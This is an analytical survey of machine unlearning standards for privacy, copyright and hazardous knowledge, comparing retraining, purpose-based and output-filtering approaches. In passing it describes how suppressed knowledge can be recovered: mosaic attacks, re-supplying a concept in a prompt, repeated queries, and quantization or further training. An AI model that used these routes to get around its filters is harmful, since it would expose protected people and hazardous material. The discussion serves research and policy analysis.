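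That reply doesn't work for dangerous knowledge. Suppose a model can supply the missing step of a hazardous procedure 90% of the time after training on descriptions of the procedure, and 85% of the time after training only on ordinary science. If unlearning reduces the figure to 85%, it satisfies the rule, yet the model is almost as dangerous as before. Only evidence from models trained without hazardous data can show how high the second figure really is.

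Even reducing the chance of a correct answer to 30% might not help much. If a user can check whether an answer works, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one correct answer. Asking about the woman's illness ten times, however, doesn't make anyone more certain that she has it. A 30% chance can therefore be low enough to protect a patient but too high to protect the public.

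Yoon and colleagues don't claim that retraining makes a model safe. In their view, a developer who wants a model to lose a hazardous ability, whatever its source, has a different goal and should call the work suppression and test it as such. This keeps their definition clear, but it also means they don't propose the rule as the only standard for every request. Anyone who does must accept 85% as a successful outcome and leave the remaining danger to other safeguards.

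### Copies that nobody can list

The comparison depends on the forget set, which is hard to complete. Liu gives the example of the New York Times, which could ask a developer to make a model unlearn its articles but couldn't list every quotation and reworking of them.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then collected passages whose last 25 tokens a model could produce exactly from the first 25, deleted these passages from the data, and trained new models from scratch.

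When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the retrained models could still complete up to 40% of the passages. A much stricter filter, which deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with the passages, reduced the figure to about 1% but removed about 31% of the training data. The researchers searched the original data for a random selection of the passages that the models could still complete, and found near-duplicates of every one. Under the strictest filter, more of the passages that the models could still complete were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The models were small and of an old design, and current models may be able to reconstruct more text from less related data.

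Yoon and colleagues reply that if the same information appears in data the developer is allowed to use, both the retrained and the unlearned model should be able to repeat it. This is reasonable for a licensed second copy, but not for a pirated one that the developer overlooked. It also gives developers a reason not to search thoroughly, because the more copies they miss, the more the retrained model can repeat and the less they have to remove from the unlearned model.

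### Mickey Mouse without the Mickey Mouse pictures

The same problem arises with characters as with passages. The image generator CommonCanvas draws Mickey Mouse even though it wasn't trained on unlicensed copyrighted images of him. Bogen and colleagues treat it as a ready-made example of retraining, and write that a court could find its picture substantially similar to the character. If those unlicensed images are the forget set, the counterfactual rule lets an unlearned model keep drawing Mickey as well as CommonCanvas does.

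An artist who sues for infringement has to prove copying, so a company accused of it might try to use such a model in its defense. The company could retrain its model without her work, get much the same picture, and argue that it had created the picture independently. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". The new training data may contain other copies or adaptations of her work. CommonCanvas, for example, learned what Mickey looks like from photographs of Disney's own character at Disney World. This differs from the Supreme Court's example, in which neither poet had access to the other's poem. Cohen quotes a blunt version of the objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who write that a person who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

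Retraining is unreliable evidence for the artist too. Two models trained on identical data can produce different pictures from the same prompt, so if the picture changes when the company retrains without her work, that doesn't prove her work was the cause.

Cohen's clean room would remove the photographs along with the unlicensed images. A model that still drew Mickey would then have a much better claim to independent creation. But someone would have to work out which items in the training data derive from which works. Cohen considers a closely related task, building a dataset in which no two items derive from the same copyrighted work. This seems feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and "hopeless" for the quantities needed to train a large general model from scratch.

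### Comparing with a model that nobody has trained

The definition allows for randomness because it compares ranges of models, not single ones. But the comparison takes a lot of computation, because a single retrained model gives little information about the whole range. The organizers of a 2023 competition asked each entrant for 512 unlearned models and compared them with 512 retrained ones. This was feasible because the models were small networks trained on pictures of faces. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on the competition, fixes δ at a small value and estimates ε for each method.

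Retraining a large language model even once is expensive, so Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a version of the original saved before it was trained on the forget set. They ask researchers to state what the substitute fails to capture. A smaller model is a poor guide to inference in particular, because it may be unable to make deductions that a large model would make from the same data.

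The usual tests can also miss the people most at risk. The two inequalities must hold for every forget set, but researchers generally choose one at random, so it seldom includes unusual records. Wei, Li and colleagues describe a collection of 535,703 emails from the energy company Enron in which the Houston area code appears 135,307 times and the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. In most of their experiments, at least 20% more information leaked about records with such rare details than about randomly chosen ones.

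Even perfect retraining does not erase what people learned from the earlier model. An insurer who got 0.90 for the woman last month and gets 0.30 today can infer that her records pointed to the illness. The comparison can also expose other people. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the median, the middle value in a list. Suppose five people have salaries of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand dollars, and a company publishes the median, 50. The highest earner then asks for deletion. For an even number of values, the paper uses the lower of the middle two, so the company now publishes 40, the salary of someone who made no request.

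They also prove that for some tasks an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by deleting them one at a time. The attack requires a new result after each deletion. A company that retrains its language model once a year, processing thousands of deletion requests together, would give an attacker far less to compare.

### Requests that name a concept

The counterfactual rule can't be applied without a forget set, and many requests name a concept instead. Yoon and colleagues note that "forget Stephen King" could refer to facts about his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the film adaptations. Each reading produces a different forget set and therefore a different retrained model. Liu adds that we often can't predict how a retrained model would behave. A model that never learned that Biden is a politician might guess at random or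 be confidently wrong.

Yoon and colleagues answer that such requests concern policy, or what a model should and shouldn't do, and so fall outside unlearning. This is consistent, but it excludes requests phrased the way most people would phrase them. Nora wants a model to forget her home town, but she doesn't have a list of documents, so the developer has to turn her request into a forget set. If that set includes the documents that name her as Paul's sister, the model will probably have to lose the inference about Tarnmouth; otherwise, it may keep it. The counterfactual rule doesn't determine whether the developer should include those documents.

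## The view that the reason for removal should set the standard

Knowing why Nora wants her home town forgotten helps the developer decide whether the documents that call her Paul's sister belong in the forget set. She doesn't want strangers to find out where she comes from, and those documents help them do it. If a historian had asked the developer to remove the same documents because they copied pages of the historian's book, Nora's relationship to Paul would be irrelevant. Supporters of purpose-based standards argue from such cases that the reason for a request should determine which inferences the developer has to prevent.

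### Three kinds of harm

People who make privacy requests object to a company handling or exposing facts about them. Nora gains little if the model stops quoting a document about her but still gives the same fact in other words, or leads a user to it through her brother. An author who makes a copyright request objects to the copying of her expression, which doesn't happen when a model works out her ending from reviews. A hazardous procedure harms people when someone uses it, whether the model memorized it or derived it.

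Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) base part of this argument on US law in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*. They criticize proposals to detect infringement with differential privacy or by comparing a model to a "safe" one. They argue that such tests forbid too much, because copyright law allows and encourages later authors to use ideas, facts and methods from earlier works. The law also permits some uses of protected expression, such as parody and short quotation, and copyright eventually expires. They argue that the tests also miss some infringement, because a model that never processed a book may have processed another book that borrowed passages from it.

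Privacy and copyright also differ in how much leaked information matters. Vyas and colleagues point out that an output can seriously violate someone's privacy by revealing a few bits of information about a training example. Whether a patient has a certain illness, for instance, is a single bit. Their copyright test, by contrast, explicitly allows a model to use a work's ideas and information.

Cohen calls the charge of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man, but also distinguishes the two. Under the clean-room definition, a user may already have a work's ideas, and the test is whether the user also ends up with its expression. A cookbook's text and photographs may be protected, for example, but the method for cooking a dish is not. Cohen also proves that differentially private training meets this definition if no two items in the training data derive from the same copyrighted work. The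 same technique can therefore serve both privacy and copyright, even though their standards differ.

Privacy may need its own definition even where retraining is affordable. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) argues that perfect retraining determines the outputs without limiting what they reveal, which a privacy definition has to do. The company that recalculated its median salary after a deletion followed the counterfactual rule exactly and still exposed another employee's pay.

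### A standard for each purpose

For hazards, the relevant quantity is *uplift*, or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The table lists a standard for each purpose.

| | Privacy | Copyright | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must go | The fact about the person, in any wording, and links that lead to it | The protected expression, including close copies and adaptations | The ability to give serious uplift |
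| What may stay | Facts about other people and patterns across a population | Facts, ideas, reviews and works out of copyright | General knowledge that gives little uplift |
| Which inferences count | Those that single out the person | Those that end in a substantially similar text | Any that help a user carry out the procedure, whatever their source |
| Who decides | The person, with a regulator or court where others have an interest | The author names the work, and a court settles what counts as copying | The developer or a government, advised by expert testers |

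The bottom row matters because someone has to set the limits of each removal. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France. Someone has to decide whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Supporters of purpose-based standards can agree with them that this is a policy decision, and add that the purpose of the removal gives the policymaker a reason to choose one answer over the other.

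In Nora's case, the developer removes the documents that connect her with Tarnmouth and those that name her as Paul's sister, but keeps the fact that Paul grew up there. The strict rule would also have allowed the developer to remove Paul's hometown instead of the sibling link, but the privacy standard favors leaving Paul's public record intact. The choice is harder if Paul's official biography mentions growing up with his sister Nora above the family bakery. A regulator might then have to decide whether voters need the sister's name. If a user pastes in Nora's own posts and asks where she grew up, the developer can only suppress the answer.

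In the novelist's case, the developer removes her sentences but leaves the reviews and the reader's page, so the model may still infer that the narrator lied. A retrained model could make the same inference, but the two rules give different results if the developer overlooks a pirated copy. The counterfactual rule lets the model keep reciting the novel, since that copy wasn't in the forget set, while the copyright standard doesn't, because the novelist objects to the recitation itself.

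For the hazardous procedure, the hazard standard can instead be stricter than the counterfactual rule. A model that can still work out the missing step from ordinary science may satisfy the counterfactual rule, but it fails the hazard standard if the step would seriously help a user cause harm. The developer may leave the model's knowledge of high school chemistry alone if testers find that it adds little to what a user could learn from a textbook. If general knowledge itself makes the model dangerous, the standard gives the developer a reason to remove or suppress that knowledge, but doesn't make this easier to do.

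### Which model to compare with

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, draw a technical distinction that supports varying the breadth of removal. Let D be the training data, S the examples a developer has collected, and S_full every example in D of the same concept or behavior. The goal of *untraining* is to match a model trained on D \ S, which is the counterfactual rule. They reserve "unlearning" for the broader goal of matching a model trained on D \ S_full, even though the developer has only S.

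Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining and the broader kind of removal with shapes. Suppose the forget set contains two circles and a star, and the remaining data include many circles but few stars. After untraining, the model still recognizes circles, because it can learn about them from the remaining data, but no longer recognizes the star in the forget set. After the broader removal, it recognizes neither shape. The two aims coincide only if the developer has found every example of what should be removed. They cite earlier experiments in which methods that worked when all the corrupted data had been identified failed badly when only some had.

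Under this classification, requests to delete a user's data count as untraining, as do requests to remove specified copyrighted texts. Removing dangerous knowledge or an artistic style calls for the broader aim. Copyright-related requests can therefore fall into either category, depending on whether someone asks to remove a text or a style. This makes it difficult to choose a standard from the purpose of a request without also specifying what is to be removed.

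The broader aim is also weaker than the hazard standard in the table, because it compares the model with one trained without any examples of the dangerous behavior, and the comparison model might still reconstruct that behavior from ordinary science. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that some general capabilities arise from so many kinds of data that no natural S_full exists, and they leave those cases to other definitions.

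### Strength of proof and breadth of removal

In 2024, Liu proposed dividing the requests differently, into two groups. *Access revocation* covers privacy and copyright, and Liu compares the data to something borrowed that the owner can ask to have back. *Model correction* covers dangerous knowledge, bias, toxicity and outdated facts.

Liu's grouping makes sense if the owner's control over data is what matters, but it obscures differences in what would satisfy each owner. Liu imagines that Bob has eaten Alice's cheesecake, and suggests that she would rather he paid her for it than vomited it up. By the same reasoning, Liu suggests markets in which companies pay for data. Payment might well satisfy a novelist, but it wouldn't stop strangers from finding Nora.

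The division also affects how much proof a developer must provide. Liu writes that access revocation may require proof that the data's influence is gone, whereas model correction can be useful without a formal guarantee, since people already deploy models they consider safe enough. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, similarly suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while a developer who wants to filter harmful knowledge may only need to suppress it. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, however, what is required depends on the area of law and the circumstances, such as whether only an unusual, adversarial use of the model exposes the information.

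The claim that hazards need the strictest rule is compatible with the claim that safety removals need less proof, because the first concerns *breadth of removal* and the second concerns *strength of proof*. Breadth is how many inferences must be removed, and strength is how good the evidence of their removal must be. A company might use its training records to prove that it retrained a model without one document, which is strong proof of a narrow removal. Another company might report that a panel of chemists tried for a month to get help from its model and failed, which is weaker proof of a much broader removal.

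A 2025 competition shows how much the evidence for forgetting can differ from the evidence for removal. It used the *LUME* benchmark (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which contains 393 invented short stories, 405 invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and 589 real biographies. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 100 submissions from 24 teams. The organizers scored each method on what the model could still recite or answer, on its general ability, and on a *membership inference attack*, an attempt to determine whether particular texts were in the training data.

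On the 7-billion-parameter model, the second-placed team scored 0.944 out of 1 for forgetting the right material and keeping the rest, compared with the winner's 0.827. But it scored only 0.048 for resisting the attack, compared with the winner's 0.847. Under the organizers' formula, this means the attack could almost perfectly distinguish texts the model had been trained on from similar texts it had not. A novelist who only wants the model to stop reciting their work might prefer the second-placed method, while a person who wants proof that a company no longer uses their data should prefer the winner's. The competition averaged the scores with equal weight, whatever the reason for removal.

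Even a good result on such an attack does not prove that a company deleted the data. Liu describes forging, in which two different datasets produce the same model, so an auditor who sees only the parameters may be unable to confirm the deletion. The company would need records of how it trained the model.

Liu is lenient about safety partly because, in 2024, the law didn't generally require developers to correct their models in this way. But the lack of a legal requirement doesn't show how much harm a failure could do, and a law that did require hazard removal would weaken the argument. A better reason for leniency is that testers can show that they failed to get dangerous help from a model, but not that everyone else will fail. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the ideal as a model in which restoring the capability takes about as many resources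 as creating it in a model that never had it. It adds that falling short of this still reduces risk, particularly for a model that users can reach only through the company's servers.

### KnowUnDo and the law

LUME applies the same tests to stories and private details. A model fails if it can answer questions about a story's content, even if it can't reproduce a sentence. By the copyright standard in the table, many of those answers would be harmless. An earlier benchmark, KnowUnDo, was designed to draw different boundaries for different purposes. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) divided the knowledge about each book or person into an *unlearn scope* and a *retention scope*, citing US copyright law, California's privacy act and the European data protection regulation.

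The copyright part covers 30 popular books, with 477 questions in the unlearn scope and 1,113 in the retention scope. Requests to revise or extend a book go in the unlearn scope, because US law gives the copyright owner the right to prepare derivative works. The retention scope includes reviews, recommendations and basic information about a book, which are typical fair use, and books whose copyright has expired. The privacy part covers 60 invented authors, with 510 questions to unlearn and 549 to retain. The model should forget an author's parents, email and address but keep the name, genre, birth details and awards.

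*Unlearn success* is the share of the first scope that the model no longer answers correctly, and *retention success* is the share of the second that it still does. Their average can mislead, because an untouched model (0 and 100) and a model that has lost everything (100 and 0) both score 50.

Most methods Tian and colleagues tried made the model forget nearly everything, including what it was meant to keep. On the private details, gradient ascent left Llama-2-7B with 96.56% unlearn success but only 2.50% retention success. Adding ordinary training on the material to keep changed the figures to 90.38% and 66.02%. Their own method, MemFlex, changes only the parts of the model where the material to forget and the material to keep pull the parameters in different directions. It reached 82.95% and 81.80%, so the model still revealed about a sixth of what it should have forgotten. On the books,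 MemFlex reached 100% and 80.18%. These models are old and small, and the results provide little evidence about what current methods can do. The study's lasting contribution was to show that a test of forgetting needs a matching list of what to keep.

The legal sorting is less convincing. The European right to erasure, as Ren and colleagues summarize it, applies when data are no longer necessary, when someone processed them unlawfully or when the person withdraws consent. These grounds depend on the reason for deletion rather than the type of fact. An author's parents may appear in every encyclopedia entry about her, and if her mother was also a novelist, readers may need to know that to understand her work. An identity thief could do more harm with her date of birth, which KnowUnDo keeps, than with her parents' names. The copyright distinction is also too simple, since a parody is a kind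 of revision and may be fair use. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only a few laws and that their categories are incomplete.

Setting one standard for a whole category also ignores what the individual asks for. *FAME* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 biographies of invented actors in five languages, includes tests that remove some facts about a person and keep others, on the grounds that real privacy requests often cover only some facts. Language matters too, because unlearning a fact in one language doesn't always remove it in another. A model could forget Nora's home town in English and still reveal it in French, which wouldn't meet her request.

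KnowUnDo classifies questions rather than the inferences that a purpose-based standard has to classify. Its scores don't show whether someone could deduce who an author's parents are from the facts in the retention scope. A test of this would need to include combinations of facts in each scope and classify the same combination differently depending on the reason for removal.

### When purposes share parameters

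Applying different standards to one model is harder than writing them down. In *GRAIL*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B and another model of similar size on both parts of KnowUnDo, then tried to remove the private and copyrighted material while keeping what each part marks for retention.

The method starts with four sets of examples, one to unlearn and one to retain for each of two purposes. It replaces the correct answers with random ones and calculates how strongly each parameter would have to change. It then freezes parameters that rank highly for both unlearning and retention, and those that rank highly for retention for both purposes. It updates the remaining parameters using gradient ascent on the material to forget and ordinary training on the material to keep.

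The table gives the Llama results in percent. "Forgotten" is unlearn success and "kept" is retention success.

| Procedure | Private: forgotten | Private: kept | Copyright: forgotten | Copyright: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy only | 89.90 | 74.68 | 26.83 | 92.77 |
| Copyright only | 19.68 | 84.96 | 99.81 | 79.31 |
| Privacy, then copyright | 95.94 | 66.94 | 99.86 | 75.57 |
| Copyright, then privacy | 96.46 | 47.34 | 100.00 | 81.46 |
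| Both datasets combined | 94.32 | 60.50 | 82.59 | 78.63 |
| GRAIL | 90.72 | 85.34 | 98.75 | 93.87 |

Removing only the private details also made the model fail on more than a quarter of the copyright material that nobody had yet asked it to forget. The model kept 47.34% of the harmless facts about the authors when the copyright removal came first, and 66.94% when the privacy removal came first. This is awkward for purpose-based standards, because what a person loses shouldn't depend on whether a publisher's request arrived before hers.

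Kim and colleagues trace these effects to shared parameters. They took the 10% of parameters most relevant to each set and measured the overlap between sets as a share of all the parameters in either. The overlap reached 61% within one purpose and 34% across purposes, compared with about 5% for two random selections of that size. But the comparison covers only the four sets, so some of the overlap may come from parameters that matter for answering any question.

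GRAIL's results suggest that the interference is partly an engineering problem. It kept more of the harmless material than any other procedure in the table while forgetting nearly as much. But the researchers had advantages that a real developer would lack. They had recently put the material into the models through a small set of added parameters, they carried out the unlearning on those parameters, and they had complete lists of what to forget and what to keep.

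### Texts that fall under two purposes

No choice of parameters helps if one text falls under two standards that give different answers. Suppose a journalist publishes a biography of Paul with a chapter about his childhood in Tarnmouth with Nora. The journalist asks the developer to stop the model from reproducing the book, and Nora asks the developer to make it forget her home town. Under the copyright standard, the model must lose the wording of the whole chapter but may keep the facts, including Nora's home town. The privacy standard requires removing that one fact in any wording, but allows the model to reproduce the rest of the chapter word for word.

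Supporters of purpose-based standards can reply that the strictest applicable rule should govern each item. This doesn't settle the case, because neither standard is stricter overall: copyright covers more of the chapter's sentences, while privacy covers more paraphrases and inferences. The reply works better if the developer has to satisfy every standard that applies. The model then loses the chapter's wording and anything that connects Nora with Tarnmouth, but can still describe Paul's childhood in other words. The two standards don't conflict here, because copyright law allows a model to keep the facts in a book but doesn't require it to.

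The experiment by Kim and colleagues doesn't test this reply. Its private details belong to invented authors and its copyrighted books are real, so no passage falls under both standards. Their results do suggest that satisfying several standards at once could cause more collateral loss than satisfying any one of them alone.

Applying the strictest rule is much harder to defend when one of the purposes is safety. A chemistry textbook is protected by copyright, and parts of it may help someone complete a hazardous procedure. If the hazard standard applies to every passage that could contribute, the strictest rule removes a large part of chemistry, which is the overreach that the purpose-based view was supposed to avoid. Supporters of that view would have to apply the standard to the uplift that the whole model gives, not to each passage, and a rule for sorting individual texts can't settle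 that question.

Applying every relevant standard stops a developer from choosing the purpose with the weakest requirements, which was one of the arguments for a single rule. But it also rewards anyone who can add a purpose with broader requirements. A novelist who has drawn on her own childhood could call the plot personal information and ask for its removal along with the sentences. A politician could call an embarrassing report a privacy matter, and a company could call criticism of its product a security risk. Someone independent of both the requester and the developer would have to check the stated reason before the unlearning began.

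## The view that outputs, not stored knowledge, should be regulated

Even after someone has checked Nora's reasons, the developer still has to find and delete the right knowledge. Some researchers think regulators should care less about this deletion and set rules for what reaches the user. No consistency standard would then apply to stored knowledge. Nora would have what she needs if nobody could get the company's chatbot to reveal her home town, even if the model's parameters still encoded it.

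Much of the argument comes from Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars who posted their paper in 2024 and published a version at NeurIPS in 2025. They accept that some laws require removing data. But they suspect that people who ask for unlearning often care most about outputs, and that researchers who want to influence policy might do better to work on suppression.

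### Five mismatches between aims and methods

Bogen and colleagues describe five ways in which the methods of unlearning fall short of what people want from it:

1. Suppressing outputs doesn't replace removing training data. If a law requires a company to delete a photograph from its training data, a filter that hides the photograph doesn't comply.
2. Removing training data doesn't guarantee a change in outputs. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and still have a model that draws him, because it learned from photographs of people in Halloween costumes.
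3. A model is not the same as its outputs, which also depend on the prompt. A user can paste a deleted document into a conversation and ask the model to explain it.
4. An output is not the same as its use. Someone with a recipe for a toxic substance may lack only the details of one ordinary reaction, which the model would also explain to a student.
5. Unlearning affects material that nobody targeted. A filter broad enough to catch every Spider-Man would probably also catch parodies, and other superheroes in similar colors.

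Some of these mismatches support regulating outputs. If deleted material can reappear through costume photographs or a user's prompt, a rule about training data won't stop the model from producing it. Other mismatches count against regulating outputs, because a filter leaves the unlawful photograph's influence in the model and can't predict what someone will do with a harmless answer about chemistry.

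### The tiger and the zebra

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general argument about what a user can put back. It divides knowledge into axioms, the basic facts a model holds, and theorems, which the model can derive from them. Its example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

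Suppose a developer doesn't want its model to reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat", so if a user types that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". The developer could prevent it by removing "striped" as well, but the model would then be worse at answering permitted questions about zebras.

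Retraining from scratch doesn't help, because the user supplies the missing definition. The strict rule helps only if the developer is willing to lose the model's knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to keep a topic out of use must also filter prompts and answers for as long as the model is in service.

The argument is conceptual, and its example is an easy case because a user can define a tiger in a few words. A user who had to supply most of a long procedure would hardly need the model, so the argument is weaker when the user must already know more. It is stronger for models that reason better, because they can do more with a short hint.

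Shumailov and colleagues direct this criticism only at *unlearning for content regulation*, which removes whatever knowledge the developer believes would lead to forbidden content, regardless of which data it came from. They expressly exempt *unlearning for privacy*, which removes knowledge that came from a specified part of the training data and has the counterfactual rule as its standard.

A person who withdraws her data wants the model to stop depending on it, and retraining without it achieves this no matter what a user types later. But a developer who wants to keep the model from helping anyone with a weapon hasn't succeeded if one sentence in a prompt restores that help.

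But the exemption covers privacy only in the sense of withdrawing data. Nora wants to keep strangers from learning where she comes from, which is closer to content regulation. Even if the developer deletes every document that names her as Paul's sister, a user who knows they are siblings can tell the model so and ask where she probably grew up. The tiger argument therefore applies to her case too.

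### Reasonable effort, judged one law at a time

If no method can guarantee the result, regulators can still judge the steps a developer took. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a court or regulator might expect a company to remove the specified data and suppress related outputs. If the company had done both and the model still produced something close to the deleted material, the regulator would look at how the company responded rather than seek a massive fine. Bogen and colleagues compare language models with personal computers, which nobody can make impossible to use for fraud without removing the flexibility that makes them useful.

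A 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court offers a precedent for regulating outputs. The case concerned people's requests that Google drop links from searches for their names. The court required Google to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for EU countries, and to prevent users there, or "at the very least, seriously discourage" them, from reaching the links through such a search. As Bogen and colleagues read the ruling, Google didn't necessarily have to delete the information from its underlying storage.

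The BVDW (2025), a German trade association for digital businesses, uses the court's search-engine rulings to argue that people's rights should apply to a language model's output and not to the model. The association has an interest in this reading, which would spare companies from retraining. The comparison with search engines is also imperfect, because Google can identify a link and remove it. A language model composes a new answer each time, so nobody can list in advance all the answers that would expose Nora.

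France's data protection authority, CNIL, applies a version of reasonable effort to language models. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) describes retraining as the most effective response to an erasure request. Where retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filters, provided the company shows that they work and that users can't get around them. A company can also use a filter in the months before its next scheduled retraining.

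CNIL decides what is proportionate by weighing the sensitivity of the data against the cost to the company. A developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be removed from a large model that accurately describes public officials. But if a model built for insurers reveals how much a claimant received, the developer must in principle offer that person a solution.

"Reasonable" needs some measure, or companies will supply their own. Bogen and colleagues expect testers to try to extract the suppressed information and report how hard it was. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, want a statistical guarantee. In the simplest case, where a grader checks whether each answer is correct, their definition requires that

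Pr[correct answer, on retained material] ≥ 1 − α, and

Pr[no correct answer, on forgotten material] ≥ β.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model must answer at least 95% of questions about retained material correctly and fail on at least 99% of questions about forgotten material. A developer may achieve this by changing the parameters, filtering, or both. An auditor needs only test questions and doesn't have to compare the model with a retrained one.

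Alkhatib and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on the retrained model. When they retrained an image classifier without the forget set, the accuracy of its first guess on the forgotten images fell from 84% to 33%. But when they asked for a shortlist of plausible labels, it included the right one almost as often as before, so most of the information was still available.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They changed the parameters of five image classifiers by at most 2%, and accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. They conclude that having parameters close to a retrained model's guarantees little about how a model behaves. This is a fair objection to methods that only bring one set of parameters near another, but not to the (ε, δ) form of the counterfactual rule, which doesn't measure the distance between parameters.

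The guarantee from Alkhatib and colleagues holds only if users' questions resemble the test questions, and an attacker will look for questions that don't. They recognize this problem and hope that statistical methods designed for changing conditions will reduce it. Repeated attempts are also a problem, as with the hazardous procedure, because a 1% chance of revealing a passage becomes a 63% chance over 100 independent tries.

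### Standards for a system

Bogen and colleagues also want researchers to test each method against one specific body of law, because general claims about compliance are likely to be wrong. Experts took a similar view at a July 2025 roundtable, where the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, had invited data protection regulators from around the world to discuss unlearning with academic researchers. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports that the experts thought a method for preventing word-for-word copying should be tested on whether the model copies text, not on whether it can summarize it, and that a method for protecting a person should be tested on whether the model reveals facts about them in any wording.

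This view therefore also leads to standards that vary by domain. Unlike the purpose-based view, it applies them to the whole system, which includes the model, its filters, its hidden instructions and the rules about who may use it. An auditor would check whether users can get the system to provide Tarnmouth, pages of the novel, or serious help with the hazardous procedure.

This is an improvement for Nora's brother, Paul, because the developer no longer has to remove from the model either where he grew up or who his family is. Voters can still ask where Paul grew up, while the system declines to name Nora's home town.

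But someone still has to decide which inferences the system should block. Suppose a user asks where Nora grew up, gets a refusal, and then asks who her brother is and where he grew up. A filter that checks each answer separately may allow both answers about her brother, Paul. Shumailov and colleagues warn that "mosaic attacks", which assemble forbidden information from permitted pieces, may also defeat a model trained to treat a subject as off limits. The developer must either refuse some questions about Paul or accept that a patient user can find the town. A consistency standard for stored knowledge poses the same choice, although a refusal is easier to reverse than a deletion.

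The roundtable's experts agreed that developers did not yet routinely unlearn material by retraining models or directly changing their parameters, and that most relied on filters. At least one objected that users can bypass filters, and argued that regulators should care about what a model stores, whatever it usually reveals. Gray and Smith report the experts' opinions and attribute none to the regulators. Two of the four academics they name also worked on the paper by Bogen and colleagues, so the roundtable isn't independent support for the five mismatches.

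### Filters have to know what they hide

A filter that blocks an address has to store it, and a filter that blocks Spider-Man probably has to learn what he looks like. Bogen and colleagues mention an uncomfortable older case in which Facebook asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could recognize and block copies that others posted without consent.

Some newer methods depend on the same kind of knowledge. In *Divergence Decoding* (2026), the developer trains two small models, one on the forget set and one on the material to keep, and uses the difference between them to steer a large model's answers. The developer can later train a single model to imitate the steered answers, so that the small ones don't have to run alongside it. But the developer must first train a model specifically on the material that someone asked to have forgotten. A novelist who objects only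 to copies of her pages may accept this, but a patient who wants the company to stop using her records is unlikely to.

A list of blocked names is itself sensitive. CNIL prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have objected. One such rule is to detect and replace personal details in any answer that doesn't need them. CNIL warns that a blacklist can change the pattern of answers enough for an outsider to work out who is on it. Shumailov and colleagues see a similar risk with hazards, since a user can infer from a refusal to explain one chemical recipe that the recipe is worth pursuing.

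Filters can also hide too much. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about him. A more capable filter might now separate a birthday from the rest of a biography, but it would still need a rule for anything that implies the birthday, such as a report of his fortieth birthday party.

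### Models that anyone can download

Filters are of little use once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download. Whoever runs the model decides whether to add a filter, and a person who wants the hidden material won't add one. CNIL expects the model's provider to make sure somebody applies the necessary measures, and suggests contracts that require users to install updated versions. Such a contract can work between two companies, but a provider would probably struggle to enforce it against thousands of anonymous users.

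Before publishing the model, the developer can instead train it to withhold the material. This still suppresses the material rather than removing it. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which a little further training restored supposedly forgotten information. Quantization, a routine step that stores the parameters less precisely to save memory, also restored it, so someone doing either may recover the information by accident.

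For downloadable models, a rule about outputs also needs a rule about stored knowledge. Regulators must either bar developers from publishing models that contain the material or accept that some users will extract it. Supporters of regulating outputs can fairly reply that nobody has a reliable method for removing the knowledge either, so the practical choice is whether to publish the model at all.

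### Duties about using data

Some people object to a model being trained on their data, whatever it outputs. A patient might let a hospital use her records for one project, then learn that a company trained a model on them. Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing outputs may be irrelevant if her complaint is that she never consented. By the same reasoning, she may have no complaint if the model can still infer something about her from data that other people willingly provided.

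The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, advises in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024) that filtering a model's outputs does not generally count as erasure under European law, because data that can be linked to a person may remain available to the model. It still considers filters useful for protecting people from particular outputs. The DSK's advice is compatible with CNIL's position that filters leave the data in the model.

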